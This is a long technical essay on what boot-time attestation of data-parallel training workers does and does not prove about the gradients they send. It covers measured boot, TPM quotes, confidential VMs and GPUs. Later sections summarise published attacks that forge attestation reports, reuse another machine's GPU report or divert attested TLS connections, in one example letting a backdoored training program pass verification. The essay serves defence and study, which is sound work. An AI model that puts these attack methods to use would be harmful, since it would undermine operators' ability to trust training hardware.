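# What boot-time attestation of a training worker guarantees about the gradients it sends

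## Gradients in data-parallel training and how measured boot works

In boot-time attestation, a computer sends another party signed evidence of the firmware and software it started with. Network operators use it to find machines that someone has tampered with or that run outdated code. Developers could also use it when training large AI models. They spread this training over many machines, called workers, and each worker repeatedly computes a gradient, a long list of numbers that specifies how to change the model. The workers average their gradients and use the result to update the model, so one bad gradient affects the whole model. Whether clean start-up evidence from every worker lets a developer conclude that the gradients are correct depends on how the averaging works and what the evidence records.

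### One step of data-parallel training

A neural network has many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on given examples. The gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as one weight increases, so moving every weight a small amount in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry lowers the loss.

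A single accelerator (a GPU or a similar chip) is too slow to do this at scale. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on the network traffic of training, estimate that one GPU would need more than three years to train a model of about 1.3 billion weights on a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Data parallelism is the simplest remedy. Every worker holds a full copy of the model and reads its own portion of the training data, called its shard. With N workers, one training step runs as follows:

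1. Worker i takes a batch of examples from its shard and computes gᵢ, the gradient of the average loss on that batch.
2. The workers combine their gradients into the average ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N.
3. Every worker applies the same update to its copy: new weights = old weights − η·ḡ, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move.

Many training programs use a more elaborate formula in the last step, but its input is still the average, ḡ. According to PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026), a design note for a widely used training library, the copies stay identical because one process sends its weights to all the others at the start, and every copy receives the same averaged gradient from then on.

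The second step uses an operation called all-reduce, which combines one vector from each participant and returns the result to all of them. Avesani and colleagues give an example with eight GPUs and a model of about 128 million weights. For each update, each GPU processes 65,536 tokens (524,288 across all eight) and contributes a gradient of about 256 megabytes, at two bytes per weight. In the common ring version of the all-reduce, the GPUs cut the gradient into eight pieces and pass the pieces around a circle. Each GPU adds its own numbers to the running sum before passing a piece on, and the finished sums then go around once more so that every GPU has all of them. By the tutorial's formula, each GPU sends about 448 megabytes per update. Most of what a GPU receives is already a partial sum, so no GPU ever holds another's complete gradient.

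The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so developers divide the layers, or the arithmetic inside each layer, among several accelerators. They run several copies of the divided model in parallel and still average the gradients across copies. A worker, meaning one machine with its accelerators, may therefore compute only part of a copy's gradient.

Splitting a batch into shards of equal size does not mathematically change its gradient, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this by dividing a batch into four shards, averaging their gradients and comparing the result with the gradient of the undivided batch. The two agree to within 1.49 × 10⁻⁸. The difference is rounding error. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so even the order of addition can change the last digits. A gradient is therefore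 correct if, up to rounding error, it is the one the intended program computes from the intended weights, data and settings.

An incorrect gradient from one worker can move a weight in the wrong direction. For example, four workers train a model with two weights, both equal to 1.0, and compute the gradients (0.2, −0.4), (0.4, −0.2), (0.3, −0.3) and (0.3, −0.3). The average is (0.3, −0.3), so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weights become 0.97 and 1.03. If the fourth worker sends (−2.1, −0.3) instead, the first entry of the average becomes (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 2.1) / 4 = −0.3, and the first weight rises to 1.03 instead of falling to 0.97. All four copies of the model receive the same wrong update, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

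With N workers, an error δ in one worker's gradient shifts the average by δ/N. Adding workers reduces this shift, but a plain average doesn't limit the size of δ. A worker that had the sum S of the other gradients could produce any average t by sending N·t − S. The altered entry above comes from this formula: 4 × (−0.3) − 0.9 = −2.1.

### Hashes and the extend rule

Start-up evidence is built from cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash can identify a piece of code without containing any of it. A measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware, software or configuration that a machine takes and records before that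 piece runs.

Computers start in stages. Firmware on the main circuit board first prepares the hardware, then loads a small program called the bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a measured boot, each stage measures the next one before handing control to it. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay describe this procedure for routers and switches in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Servers with the same chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), record their measurements in the same way. The TPM is a security processor with its own keys and between eight and twenty-four registers for measurements, each of which holds a single hash.

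Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them:

new register = H(old register ∥ new measurement)

H is the hash function, and ∥ joins the two strings end to end. One register can therefore represent a sequence of measurements of any length. Only a restart returns the boot registers to their starting value.

A toy version replaces SHA-256 with a rule that multiplies the old register value by 7, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after division by 101. The register starts at 0, and the approved firmware, bootloader and kernel have the measurements 12, 45 and 30.

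| Start-up | Measurements, in order | Register after each stage |
|---|---|---|
| All stages approved | 12, 45, 30 | 12, 28, **24** |
| Firmware changed | 13, 45, 30 | 13, 35, **73** |
| Bootloader changed | 12, 46, 30 | 12, 29, **31** |
| Kernel changed | 12, 45, 31 | 12, 28, **25** |

Changing any stage or the order of the stages alters the final value. Swapping the last two measurements, for example, leaves the register at 35. The toy rule is easy to cheat, though, because after the changed bootloader, a kernel with the measurement 23 would bring the register back to 24. With SHA-256, an attacker would have to find a kernel whose hash equals one particular 256-bit value, which nobody can do.

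Each stage must measure the next one before running it. Fedorkow and colleagues intend their procedure to address the "Lying Endpoint" problem, in which malicious software takes over a machine and also stops the machine from reporting it. A malicious bootloader gets control only after the firmware has put the bootloader's hash into the register, and no later extension can remove it.

The chain of measurements starts with code that nothing earlier has measured. Together with the hardware that stores and signs the measurements, this code forms the root of trust. Fedorkow and colleagues state that the verifier must assume the first measurement is correct, and that there must be no way to reset the registers without running that first code again. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how a verifier comes to accept such a component.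 The machine produces no evidence about it, so the manufacturer vouches for it in a signed statement called an endorsement.

A final register value does not show which components went into it, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists every measurement and what it belongs to. The log is left unsigned because anyone can check it by applying the extend rule to its entries in order and comparing the result with the register. The firmware, bootloader and kernel run once and in a fixed sequence, so there is usually a single expected value and the verifier can check the register alone. After that, programs start in an order that varies from one boot to the next, so the verifier has to go through the log entry by entry.

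### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot, which people often confuse with measured boot, decides whether code may run at start-up. *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), explains the version found on most current computers. The firmware holds a deny list and an allow list, which contain hashes of particular programs and certificates for the keys that sign programs. It runs a program only if the program matches the allow list and not the deny list, so unsigned and unknown code does not start. These checks happen on the machine itself, and the NSA points out that Secure Boot has no mechanism for proving its state to an outside party, apart from commands that a local administrator can enter.

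Measured boot doesn't block anything. A machine with a modified kernel starts as usual but ends up with a different register value, which has no effect until someone checks it. *What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux* describes a hybrid called trusted boot, in which the machine compares each measurement with an expected value as it boots and halts at the first mismatch.

Secure Boot and measured boot can run side by side, but the NSA warns administrators that enabling TPM attestation does not enable Secure Boot. When both are active, the TPM also records Secure Boot's keys and lists in register 7, so a remote party can check which rules the firmware was enforcing. Because even this evidence reaches the remote party through the measurements, a developer who wants to know what a remote worker booted relies on measured boot.

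### The remote attestation exchange

Measurements are of use to others only once they leave the machine in a form that nobody can alter on the way. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish three roles: the attester produces the evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party acts on the verdict. In a training run the worker is the attester, and the relying party is whichever system admits workers to the run. One computer can be both verifier and relying party. The exchange, as Fedorkow and colleagues lay it out, goes like this:

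1. In advance, the supplier of the software publishes signed reference values, the measurements that approved components should produce. The maker of the machine issues a certificate for the attestation key, a private signing key that never leaves the TPM.
2. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number for a single use, and sends it to the worker with a request for certain registers.
3. The TPM combines the register values with the nonce and signs the package with the attestation key. The worker sends this signed package, called a quote, along with the event log.
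4. The verifier checks that the signature is valid, that the nonce is the one it sent, that the log entries reproduce the register values, that the entries it cares about match the reference values, and that the answer arrived within the time limit.
5. If any check fails, the machine should not be trusted.

Without the nonce, a worker could send a copy of a clean report from last month. Birkholz and colleagues explain that with the nonce, the verifier can be sure that the TPM signed the report after the verifier generated the nonce. The measurements the signature covers still date from boot, which may have been long before.

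Keylime's *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for an open-source attestation tool, distinguishes the component that measures from the component that certifies. The firmware and bootloader write the log, and the TPM does not check whether their entries are true. Its signature certifies only that it received those entries in that order. A verifier accepts the log because it has grounds to trust both the TPM and the measuring code, which an earlier stage measured.

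The relying party decides what to do after a successful check. The verdict may be a plain yes or no, or a longer set of findings to which the relying party applies its own rules. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. A training operator could similarly require both approved software and a machine on a specific list. The verdict can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the worker obtains a signed verdict and presents it wherever it needs admission. In the background-check model, the worker gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the verdict.

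### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Much training takes place on rented hardware, where the customer's software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical host with others. The host's software can normally read and change everything in the virtual machine's memory. A confidential virtual machine prevents this by having the processor encrypt its memory and isolate it from the host. NVIDIA's *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* lists AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's Realm as examples, and notes that applications inside need no changes. The processor can act as the root of trust by attesting the protected environment, including its firmware. According to Keylime, a virtual TPM in the same environment can then extend the chain through the bootloader and kernel, provided that the verifier ties each quote to a specific virtual machine.

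Gradients, however, come mostly from GPUs, and a GPU is a separate device with its own memory and firmware. NVIDIA's H100, part of the Hopper generation, was the first GPU to offer confidential computing. With Hopper, NVIDIA added an on-chip root of trust and a measured boot of the GPU. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* explains that each H100 also holds a unique private key, which the manufacturer sets in the chip's fuses during production and for which NVIDIA issues a certificate. The GPU can therefore sign its own report, which covers its firmware, among other things.

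The virtual machine's owner starts the GPU check from inside the machine, where the GPU's driver also runs. NVIDIA operates a remote verifier, a service that supplies reference values, and another that reports whether a certificate is still valid. The processor and the GPU each have their own protected environment, so a customer needs evidence from both. Intel has worked with NVIDIA on a single service that checks the two together. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of NVIDIA's system, reports that existing applications run on it without modification, so a training program can compute the same gradients inside the protected environment as outside it.

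## The argument from an attested boot to a correct gradient

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,024 workers for 60 days. Worker 17 boots on day 0 and sends an attestation report. The signature is valid and every measurement matches its reference value, so the verifier accepts the report and the worker joins the run. It does not restart before day 60. If a training step takes ten seconds, worker 17 sends 518,400 gradients in that time, all on the basis of one attestation report. To conclude from the report that any one of those gradients is correct, the developer needs an exact definition of "correct" and several assumptions, only some of which the report supports.

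### What counts as a correct gradient

The gradient at step t depends on the program P and on four inputs: the weights θ_t, the batch B_t, the seed s_t and the settings c. The seed is the number from which the program generates its random draws, for example to switch off random parts of the network during training. The settings include such things as the length of text the program processes at once. Let P(θ_t, B_t, s_t, c) be the gradient that the intended program would produce from the intended inputs without any rounding. The gradient g that the worker sends is correct if

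‖g − P(θ_t, B_t, s_t, c)‖ ≤ τ

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and τ is a tolerance for rounding error.

In this definition, θ_t stands for the weights that every copy of the model should hold after the previous update, whatever happened earlier in the run. If another worker sent a bad gradient on day 3, worker 17 can still send a correct one on day 40, though it will be the correct gradient of a damaged model. *BIND*, a design by Shi, Perrig and Van Doorn for attesting distributed programs, uses a stricter rule. It counts data as genuine if the data is a genuine outside input or if genuine code derived it from genuine data. Under that rule, no worker's gradient would be genuine after day 3, because θ_t depends on every earlier gradient. The definition above is more useful for judging one worker.

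The argument also takes the intended program as given. Parno, McCune and Perrig (2010) distinguish whether a program computes a certain function from whether that function is what the programmer intended. A developer who chose the wrong loss function will receive correct gradients of that loss, and no evidence about the workers can reveal the mistake.

The tolerance τ cannot be zero, because the order in which a computer adds numbers affects the rounding. With three significant digits, for example, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on the hardware. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu,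 Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) summed lists of random numbers, then shuffled the lists and summed them again. At a precision of about sixteen digits, the two totals differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for 100 numbers and by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³ for a million. They also ran one parallel sum ten times on the same processor and got five different totals, which agreed to fifteen digits.

Training generally uses lower-precision number formats. In BF16, a common two-byte format, the final rounding alone can change a value by 1 part in 256, according to *DTX* (2026), a design for a training chip. Results can also differ between hardware and software versions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that matrix multiplication usually gives the same result each time on one device, but that two GPU architectures may use different routines for it.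 PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with the same seed (*Reproducibility*, 2026). A developer who insisted on bit-for-bit equality could therefore reject honest workers because of a software update or a mixture of GPU types.

Exact equality is possible, but it slows training. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model so that anyone can replay a step on different hardware and get exactly the same bits. They fixed the order of every sum and replaced the usual random number generators, which produce different numbers from the same seed on different kinds of chip. On 48 GPUs, their system processed about 217,000 tokens per second, compared with 1,136,000 for an ordinary PyTorch version of the same model.

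The rounding error of a single sum has a known upper limit. Let u be the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in four-byte single precision. Adding K numbers one after another gives an error of at most about K·u·Σ|xᵢ|. *DTX* notes that adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, and so on through d levels, lowers the limit to d·u·Σ|xᵢ|. For 1,024 numbers, d is 10, so the limit falls from about 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ of Σ|xᵢ|. Positive and negative contributions to a gradient partly cancel, so the total can be small and its relative error large.

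A neural network chains together many such operations. *TAO* (2025), which describes a way to check neural-network results across devices, calls it impractical to carry these limits through a deep model. It instead calculates them for each operation separately and adds thresholds based on errors measured on typical inputs. A developer could set τ similarly, by running the same step on several approved machines and measuring how much the results differ.

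Shanmugavelu and colleagues point out that rounding differences can hide real mistakes in tests that use thresholds, and under the definition above, even a deliberate change smaller than τ counts as correct. Comparing single steps that start from the same weights is more informative than comparing finished models, because rounding differences build up over a run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) shows that models trained on different GPU types can be about equally accurate and yet make very different predictions.

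### The six premises

Six premises are enough to conclude that the gradient worker 17 sends at step t, on day 40, is correct.

| | Premise | A case in which it alone fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report is genuine. | An attacker extracts the attestation key from worker 17 and signs a list of approved measurements, although the worker booted an altered kernel. |
| 2 | The report comes from the machine that sends the gradients. | Worker 17 boots an altered kernel, forwards the verifier's request to a clean machine and returns that machine's report. |
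| 3 | The report covers all the code that determines the gradient, and that code is right. | Worker 17 boots an approved kernel but then loads an unmeasured mathematics library that gets some multiplications wrong. |
| 4 | The code in memory is still the code that the worker measured. | On day 20, an attacker breaks in over the network and changes the training program in memory. |
| 5 | The weights, data, order, seed and settings are the intended ones. | The approved program reads a shard to which someone has added poisoned documents, and faithfully computes their gradient. |
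| 6 | The hardware computed correctly. | A defective circuit in one GPU occasionally produces a wrong product without raising an error. |

The conclusion follows if all six premises hold. The report is genuine (premise 1), so some machine booted the code it lists, and that machine is worker 17 (premise 2). This code includes everything that determines the gradient, and it computes P up to rounding when nothing interferes with it (premise 3). The same code is in memory on day 40 (premise 4). It runs on the intended inputs (premise 5) and on hardware that carries out its instructions correctly (premise 6). The code's output can therefore differ from P(θ_t, B_t, s_t, c) only by rounding error.

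Shi and colleagues reason similarly from genuine code and genuine inputs to genuine output, but they assume that the hardware is not malicious. For training, the argument needs a separate premise that the hardware computes correctly, since a GPU that miscalculates can spoil a gradient as thoroughly as altered code. The argument also covers the gradient only until it leaves the worker. Somebody could still alter it on the network, which the workers can prevent by authenticating their messages cryptographically.

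If a premise is false, the gradient may still be correct, but the developer no longer has a reason to believe it is. For example, a worker that borrowed another machine's report may still be computing correctly. The average also depends on the other 1,023 workers. If each worker had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of sending a wrong gradient at a given step, about one step in ten would include at least one wrong gradient. Real failures are often not independent, because all the workers may run the same software image, and a faulty library in that image would affect all of them at once.

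### What the boot report contributes to each premise

The attestation report supports premise 1 directly with a signature, a certificate for the signing key and the verifier's nonce. This evidence is only as reliable as the protection of the signing key. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises either the device or the factory process that installs its keys can forge reports.

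Premise 2 needs information from outside the report. According to Keylime, each TPM has a unique built-in key, but the key's certificate does not identify the computer that contains the TPM. Someone therefore has to keep a trustworthy record of which TPM belongs to which machine. Without that record, a worker can pass off another machine's report as its own. Parno calls this a cuckoo attack in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*.

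For premise 3, the attestation report identifies the code that the machine measured, which may not include everything that affects the gradient. A matching hash shows only that this is the approved code, so whoever approved the reference values must also have been right that the code is correct. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* makes a related point about the build process. If someone tampers with the systems that turn source code into the approved image, every worker will pass attestation while running a bad image.

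On premise 4, the attestation report establishes only what the worker started with. Parno and colleagues call this a load-time guarantee. *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, a review of 110 publications by Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, distinguishes static evidence, such as hashes of program files, from dynamic evidence about how a program behaves as it runs. Boot measurements are static, so even a fresh report from worker 17 on day 40 would describe what the worker started with on day 0.

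The report can support a small part of premise 5. If the developer puts the settings file and the starting weights into the measured image, the report will include their hashes. But the weights of day 40 did not exist when the worker booted on day 0, and the worker reads most of its data long after booting. Even the choice of batch can depend on later events. Donaghy and colleagues note that with conventional data loading, changing the number of workers changes the order of the batches, so worker 17 might need different data after a few other machines drop out.

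For premise 6, the report may identify the chips and their firmware, but it contains no test of their arithmetic.

### What a boot check rules out

Boot attestation is strongest against changes to the code that starts first. Someone who controls the firmware, bootloader or kernel can alter any program that runs later, including the training program. But if premises 1 and 2 hold, comparing the report with the reference values exposes changes to that early code.

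The same comparison detects unapproved images and outdated versions, including some that Secure Boot accepts. Keylime describes attackers replacing a bootloader with an old, vulnerable version that still has a valid vendor signature. Revoking the vendor's key would stop many other systems from booting, so the firmware continues to accept the old version. A verifier whose reference values include only current bootloaders will reject it.

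Attestation can also cover a machine's configuration. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes how the company checks that servers in its Azure cloud have Secure Boot active with the right keys and lists, and that debugging, which could give an outsider access to memory, was off at boot. Microsoft also checks the policy that determines which drivers may run. When a server fails a check, Microsoft blocks all communication with it and investigates before allowing it back.

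A training operator can enforce such a check by withholding keys until the worker passes. A worker may need one key to decrypt its data, another to decrypt the model's weights and a third to connect to the other workers. Garrett, in *What does Remote Attestation buy you?*, summarizes the procedure for a new server as "Netboot, attest, obtain secrets". The server loads its software over the network, proves what it loaded and only then receives anything confidential. Similarly, Microsoft keeps the disks of confidential virtual machines locked at each boot until a verifier approves the firmware measurements.

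Each Google server has a private key that identifies it to other servers. Google seals this key, which means encrypting it so that Titan, a security chip Google designed, can decrypt it only if the server has booted the specified firmware and kernel. Servers check each other's certificates before exchanging traffic, so a server that cannot decrypt its key cannot take part in the cluster. If a server can use its key, that is therefore evidence of an approved boot, even if nobody requests an attestation report.

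In the running example, if worker 17 had booted an altered kernel on day 0, it would have had no key and the other workers would have refused its connections, so none of its gradients would have reached the average. Sealing also limits later attacks. If an attacker replaces the kernel on worker 17's disk on day 20, the new kernel doesn't run until the machine restarts, and the worker then can't unseal its key. To stay in the run, the attacker has to alter the running system in memory or change something that the boot process doesn't measure.

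Sealing also lets an operator force updates. When researchers find a flaw in a kernel, Google issues new keys that only the repaired version can unlock and revokes the old ones. Similarly, each version of Titan's own firmware can obtain the keys for itself and earlier versions, but not for later ones. An attacker who reinstalls old Titan firmware therefore loses access to everything Google has sealed to the newer version.

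Some servers contain several roots of trust, such as one for the main processor and another for the network card. Google's job scheduler can check each of them just before it assigns work, and the server receives short-lived credentials only if every check passes the policy for that machine. Google reports that most failures come from bugs in software updates rather than from attacks, and it automatically halts an update when failures rise. Such mistakes matter in training too, because PyTorch's results can vary between releases, and a worker left on an old version might send gradients outside the tolerance without any tampering. A boot check would catch the old version if the measured image included PyTorch.

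Worker 17 passed attestation on day 0 and still has its keys on day 40. Short-lived credentials would make it attest again each time they expired, but it would pass with the same boot measurements until it restarted.

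## Whether the report is genuine and comes from the machine that sends the gradients

When the verifier accepts worker 17's report on day 0, it relies on three separate properties. Authenticity means a genuine device signed the report and the measurements in it are true. Freshness means the device signed after the verifier sent its nonce. Binding means this device is the machine at the other end of the connection, the one whose gradients will enter the average.

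Freshness is the easiest property to secure, because an old report won't contain the current nonce. But the nonce doesn't stop an attacker who can sign new reports, or one who forwards the nonce to a clean machine and returns that machine's answer (a cuckoo attack). Within one building, forwarding takes so little time that a time limit is unlikely to reveal the attack.

### Forged reports

Much of the recent work on forgery concerns confidential virtual machines. When such a machine starts, the processor records a hash of its initial software image, called the launch measurement, which it signs on request. Researchers have obtained false reports from current server processors. In *TEE.fail*, disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues stole a key that let them sign any Intel report they liked. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues got genuine Intel hardware to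 sign a false measurement. In *Mior* (2026), a team at ETH Zurich did the same with AMD hardware.

| Attack | Where it produced false reports | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX, and SGX, an Intel system that protects single programs | Physical access to the server and control of its operating system |
| DDRop | Intel TDX | One short visit to the server, and control of its host software |
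| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor (the host program that runs the virtual machines) and the BIOS (the main board's firmware), plus a device such as a graphics card |

TEE.fail exploits these processors' deterministic memory encryption, in which the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the traffic between processor and memory can work out which ciphertext stands for which value. Chuang and colleagues did this with an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. They built it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment.

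The key they extracted certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports, so they could make their own attestation keys and sign reports on an unprotected machine. The server that held the extracted key had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest rating, so a verifier would have had no reason to distrust it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still verified as "UpToDate".

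The result for AMD was narrower. On a Zen 5 server processor, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not extract AMD's attestation key, so the machine's report would still be genuine. But if worker 17 used a signing key like this to identify itself to other workers, someone who stole the key could pose as worker 17 after worker 17 had passed attestation.

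Neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix this, because neither promises that its products will withstand physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for that reason. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that the researchers extended their work to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption on existing chips, so those chips will remain vulnerable.

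DDRop exploits a different gap in the same encryption. The processor can confirm that data in memory decrypts properly, but not that it is the latest value written there. De Meulemeester and colleagues built an interposer from $159 worth of parts that makes a memory module silently discard chosen writes, so the processor reads the old contents as current. They started their own virtual machine on Intel TDX and used the interposer to replace its launch measurement with that of a legitimate image. Intel's trusted firmware then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. A worker with a backdoor in its training program could pass attestation this way, and Intel would have no leaked key to revoke.

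TDX has an optional, stricter mode for protecting memory, but De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that it would not prevent this forgery. DDRop also interferes with virtual machines on AMD SEV-SNP, though the researchers describe forged reports only for Intel. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier interposers for DDR5, the memory in current servers, could only read memory traffic, and only when the memory was slowed down. DDRop runs at full speed, which makes it harder to notice.

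The Mior attack needs no circuit board. AMD's processors contain a security co-processor that signs reports. At start-up, it also fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. The co-processor relies on the chip's internal wiring to carry its writes to memory. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that the BIOS and the hypervisor configure that wiring, even though AMD's design treats both as potentially hostile. The Mior team redirected the co-processor's writes to a graphics card. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the table remained uninitialized. The team could then copy a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the co-processor signed reports that described the harmless image.

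The team tested only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Needing a graphics card is no obstacle in AI training, since most training servers contain several GPUs.

AMD does treat Mior as a flaw to fix. It lists a firmware fix dated August 12, 2026, and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. Operators then have to get a BIOS update from their server maker, so some machines will stay exposed longer.

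Earlier in 2026, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, had also forged AMD reports by misrouting the co-processor's writes. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives a minimum firmware version for each processor family, and a verifier can reject reports with a lower one. That rule does not stop Mior, which is a separate flaw. A verifier can therefore exclude only the versions that researchers already know how to attack, so a report that passed in July may not deserve trust in September.

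### Who can carry out these attacks

TEE.fail and DDRop are less of a threat to a training company that owns its building and hires everyone who enters it. The attacker would have to be an insider, get past the guards or tamper with the hardware before delivery. De Meulemeester and colleagues take seriously the threat from technicians with access to the racks and from memory modules swapped in transit, and their board takes only minutes to install. The Ritual engineer replies that attaching equipment to a live server in a guarded data center is hard to do without leaving traces, because it involves a chain of people who know what is happening.

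Control of the host matters more in such a building, because an intruder can gain it over the network. How much Mior helps the intruder depends on how the company runs its training. If the program runs directly on the server or in an ordinary virtual machine, the company already trusts the host, and anyone who controls the host can alter the gradients without forging anything. The Mior paper makes the same point about ordinary virtual machines. If the program runs in a confidential virtual machine, Mior defeats a protection that should have stopped an intruder who controls the host.

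As another defense, the owner of the hardware can attest the host as well. The Mior team had to modify the BIOS in their tests, and a measured boot of the host would record that change in its TPM. A separate TPM chip also keeps its attestation key out of the server's main memory, where an interposer could observe it. A customer who rents a virtual machine often receives evidence about only that machine, and so can't check the host.

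On rented machines, the provider's staff may control the host and have physical access to it. Even with confidential virtual machines, protection against physical attack depends on trusting the provider. Chuang and colleagues are most concerned about networks that admit any machine with a valid report, wherever it is. If a developer trained a model on such a network, each worker's owner could have weeks of unsupervised access to the hardware, and a report from a vulnerable processor would be weak evidence of what the worker is running.

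### Borrowed GPU reports

Because a GPU signs its own report, a worker needs to show that the report comes from the GPU it uses. Chuang and colleagues found that they could present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU programs without any protection. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica article from October 2025, explains that NVIDIA's reports were not bound to a particular virtual machine. The other computer's report was authentic, and it could also be fresh, since a real GPU can sign the verifier's latest nonce.

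In ordinary use, software links the processor's evidence to the GPU's. Intel (2026) describes a combined check in which a program collects evidence from the processor and from the GPU's driver, then sends both to Intel's verification service. Intel checks the processor's evidence, and NVIDIA's service checks the GPU's. The virtual machine and the GPU also exchange keys and encrypt the channel between them. If the processor's report is true, the verifier knows which software collected the GPU evidence and can rely on that software to use the same GPU for the work.

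A forged processor report removes that assurance, because the machine could then be running anything, including a program that fetches GPU reports from elsewhere. Intel warns that a GPU report alone does not provide complete confidential computing, because trust in the GPU depends on the processor's protected environment. The combined check also depends on that environment, because two reports in one message are bound to each other only if the software that put them there is trustworthy. Intel allows the GPU to be on a different server from the virtual machine, so a successful check does not show that the two are in the same chassis.

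The researchers told NVIDIA about their findings in June 2025, and Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the company acknowledged the issue. It is unclear whether NVIDIA has since changed what its GPUs sign. Intel's instructions from June 2026 still have the program collect the two kinds of evidence separately.

An operator can narrow the gap by recording which GPUs it installed in each worker and rejecting reports from any others. Intel's combined result makes this possible because it includes an identifier for each GPU, and one request can cover up to eight of them. If the operator did this for the eight GPUs in worker 17, an attacker with a forged processor report could no longer use a report from a GPU in another machine. The attacker could still present reports from worker 17's own GPUs, leave those GPUs idle and compute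 the gradients elsewhere. To prevent that, the GPU would have to sign something that only its current session with the approved virtual machine could produce.

### Diverted connections

Another machine can also impersonate a worker on the network. Most encrypted internet connections use a protocol called TLS. In its opening exchange, the handshake, the two sides agree on secret keys for the session and the server proves that it holds a certain private key. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to the handshake, so the client also learns what software the server booted. A training operator could use it to check a worker before giving it the keys to the data and the cluster.

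In January 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet presented a flaw in this scheme to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). They had modeled the protocol in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. The IETF draft *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026) explains that the flaw lets an attacker make a client accept evidence from one machine while it is connected to another. Cocos AI, which makes one of the affected products, lists others in *TLS and TEEs*, including Meta's Private Processing, which serves WhatsApp, and Contrast from Edgeless Systems.

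In a training run, the attack might start when the operator's key server connects to worker 17, which is clean, and requests a report. An attacker who has stolen the temporary private key that worker 17 uses in the handshake diverts the connection to machine X. The attacker then gets a fresh report from worker 17, and X passes it to the key server. The report has the right measurements and nonce, so the key server sends the cluster's keys to X. From then on, X can send any gradients the attacker chooses under worker 17's name.

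The attacker must first steal the key, which is difficult. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28509* (2026), a database entry on the Cocos AI flaw, suggests that an attacker might obtain it through physical access, side channels (such as timing) or transient execution attacks, which exploit work that a processor does ahead of time and then discards. *SKYFALL* describes a transient execution attack on AMD processors. According to The Hacker News, the researchers used control of the hypervisor to recover a disk-encryption key from a confidential virtual machine. For the test, they changed the machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, though they say that a real attacker could use an existing stepping technique instead. AMD lists a microcode fix dated August 12, 2026. The attack did not target TLS, but it shows that stealing a key from a protected machine does not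 always require physical access.

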